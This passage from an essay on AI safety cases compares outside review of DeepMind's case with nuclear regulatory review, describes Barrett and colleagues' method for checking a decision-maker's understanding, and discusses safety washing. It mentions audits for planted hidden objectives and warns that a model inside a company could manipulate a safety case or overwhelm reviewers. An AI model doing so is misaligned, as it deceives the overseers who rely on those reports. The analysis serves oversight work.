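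Most of the recommendations would give later reviewers what this team lacked. Developers should state which decision the case supports, which version of the model it covers, and what would make it invalid. They should supply a list of hazards, an analysis of how the model could cause harm, and an estimate of the remaining risk. Where possible, trusted reviewers should be able to run evaluations themselves, inspect transcripts, and watch the monitors operate. If a developer must keep some evidence confidential, it should say that the evidence exists and explain its role.

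| What review depends on | NRC review of an analysis method | Outside review of DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse | Staff can reject the method or limit its use | None |
| Access | Full documentation, including proprietary reports, and answers to written questions | Published documents and limited contact with the developer |
| Expertise | Agency specialists, with outside help if needed | Six people, about four person-months of work |
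| Independent checks | Staff calculations and experiments by other parties | Reanalysis of published results and comparison with past accidents |

The reviewers held DeepMind's safety case to the standard of a deployment decision, although it may have been exploratory. They tried to show that the system wasn't safe, to counter the developer's bias. They also praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and its evaluations. Even with limited access, they found problems serious enough to change what a reader should conclude from the case. However, nothing required DeepMind to respond.

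### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

Better documents won't help if the person who approves a release doesn't understand them. Time pressure adds to the problem of AI-written safety cases mentioned earlier. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a way for others to check the decision-maker's understanding.

The method adds two documents to the safety case. Domain experts write the first, the Understanding Basis, which explains how the evidence supports the argument, which simplifications are "true enough" for the decision, and where the case disagrees with outside knowledge. In the second, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make this particular decision. This includes understanding the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for considering this decision and not another.

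For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to reason through the case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. Exercises include defending the case without AI assistance and finding the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI. The decision-maker may rely on an expert for parts they can't reconstruct, but must explain why that trust is justified.

They also keep a register of what they don't understand, with a note on whether the decision depends on it. For an executive considering the coding assistant's audit, the entries might look like this:

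| Item | Executive's understanding | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How developers trained the autoencoder | Its role only | No, only on its test record | Record the gap and continue |
| How researchers measured the detection rate | Partial | Yes | Learn it, or rely on an expert and explain why |
| Whether natural objectives resemble planted ones | Poor | Yes | Don't base the release on the audit |

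The executive can reasonably rely on a specialist who knows how a detection rate works, but cannot rely on one for the last row, because no specialist yet knows how closely natural objectives resemble planted ones.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the fictional robotics company over 12 weeks, with a team of four supported by a research leader and the method's developer. The company wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work beside people. The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. It didn't fit because it relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Its harm threshold was also far too high for a company that wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

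Because of the exercise, the team limited the agent to product development and added controls on its code. They also replaced the decision to deploy it with a less critical decision to invest in further controls and evidence. Writing the personal statements made team members notice gaps in their own understanding, even though they had helped build the case.

This is encouraging evidence that the method can improve a decision. But nobody took the tests the team designed, so the trial doesn't show whether the method can catch an executive who doesn't understand. The people who developed the method also took part in the trial, and the only other scenario was a sketch based on a book's argument about superintelligence.

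The Personal Understanding Statement goes beyond the NRC's requirement that a qualified engineer could follow the documents, because it also addresses whether the person deciding has actually followed them. This matters more when AI systems help to produce the evidence. Barrett and colleagues warn that a model inside a company could manipulate the safety case or overwhelm reviewers with complexity. If the coding assistant or a closely related model wrote the audit report, the executive would need a reason to trust the report beyond its clarity.

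### Borrowing the procedure without the institution

Nuclear regulation is changing. In November 2025, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf criticised the weakening of nuclear regulation for the sake of AI, and Barrett and colleagues cite her on how pressure for speed reduces scrutiny. The NRC's July 2026 proposal raises the same concern. According to Nuclear News, the agency expects the proposal to save itself and the industry up to $1.86 billion, and its chairman justified the changes by citing new technologies and the country's energy needs. In a separate proposal in April, the NRC (2026) sought to make more direct use of earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War.

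The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the July proposal overall and notes that it still requires safety margins and several layers of protection. But the committee warns that the breadth and speed of the changes could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed rules could create new vulnerabilities.

The proposal would let reactor owners change some analysis methods without prior review, but an owner needs an acceptable verification and validation programme to qualify and operates under a licence that the NRC can suspend. An AI developer might argue that reactor owners also assess their own changes, but that comparison would omit these constraints, which are an important difference.

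A developer could grade its audit with V&V 40's factors and truthfully describe the result as following medical-device practice, but many readers would wrongly assume that someone outside the company could have refused approval. Alaga and colleagues use the term "safety washing" for claims that a company's framework is better than it is, and they doubt that the public can detect this without independent verification.

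There is still a good case for adopting the procedure before any law requires it. The DeepMind reviewers could find a weak premise because the company had written its premises down. A general assurance that the model was safe would have given them much less to examine. Alaga and colleagues also argue that future regulators should start developing the necessary skills early. Medical devices offer a partial precedent, since engineers published V&V 40 in 2018, five years before the FDA's final guidance on credibility. But the FDA could already refuse a device in 2018, so this history doesn't show that a voluntary procedure works without a regulator that has that power.

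Developers who disclose voluntarily can also stop. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their criticism could discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and a developer that stops publishing avoids the criticism and loses little. An applicant to the NRC can't do this, because the NRC won't approve an application without the documents.

The worry about legitimacy is therefore a strong objection to calling a self-assessed audit "approved" or comparing it with a licensed reactor calculation. It is little reason to skip the assessment, because even a self-assessment can expose missing false-alarm rates and untested assumptions. Developers could reduce the risk of misleading people by publishing the limits of the review with the grades. For the coding assistant, the statement might be: "Outside reviewers read the audit report but could not run the tools. The company chose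 the questions, and no one outside it could stop the release."
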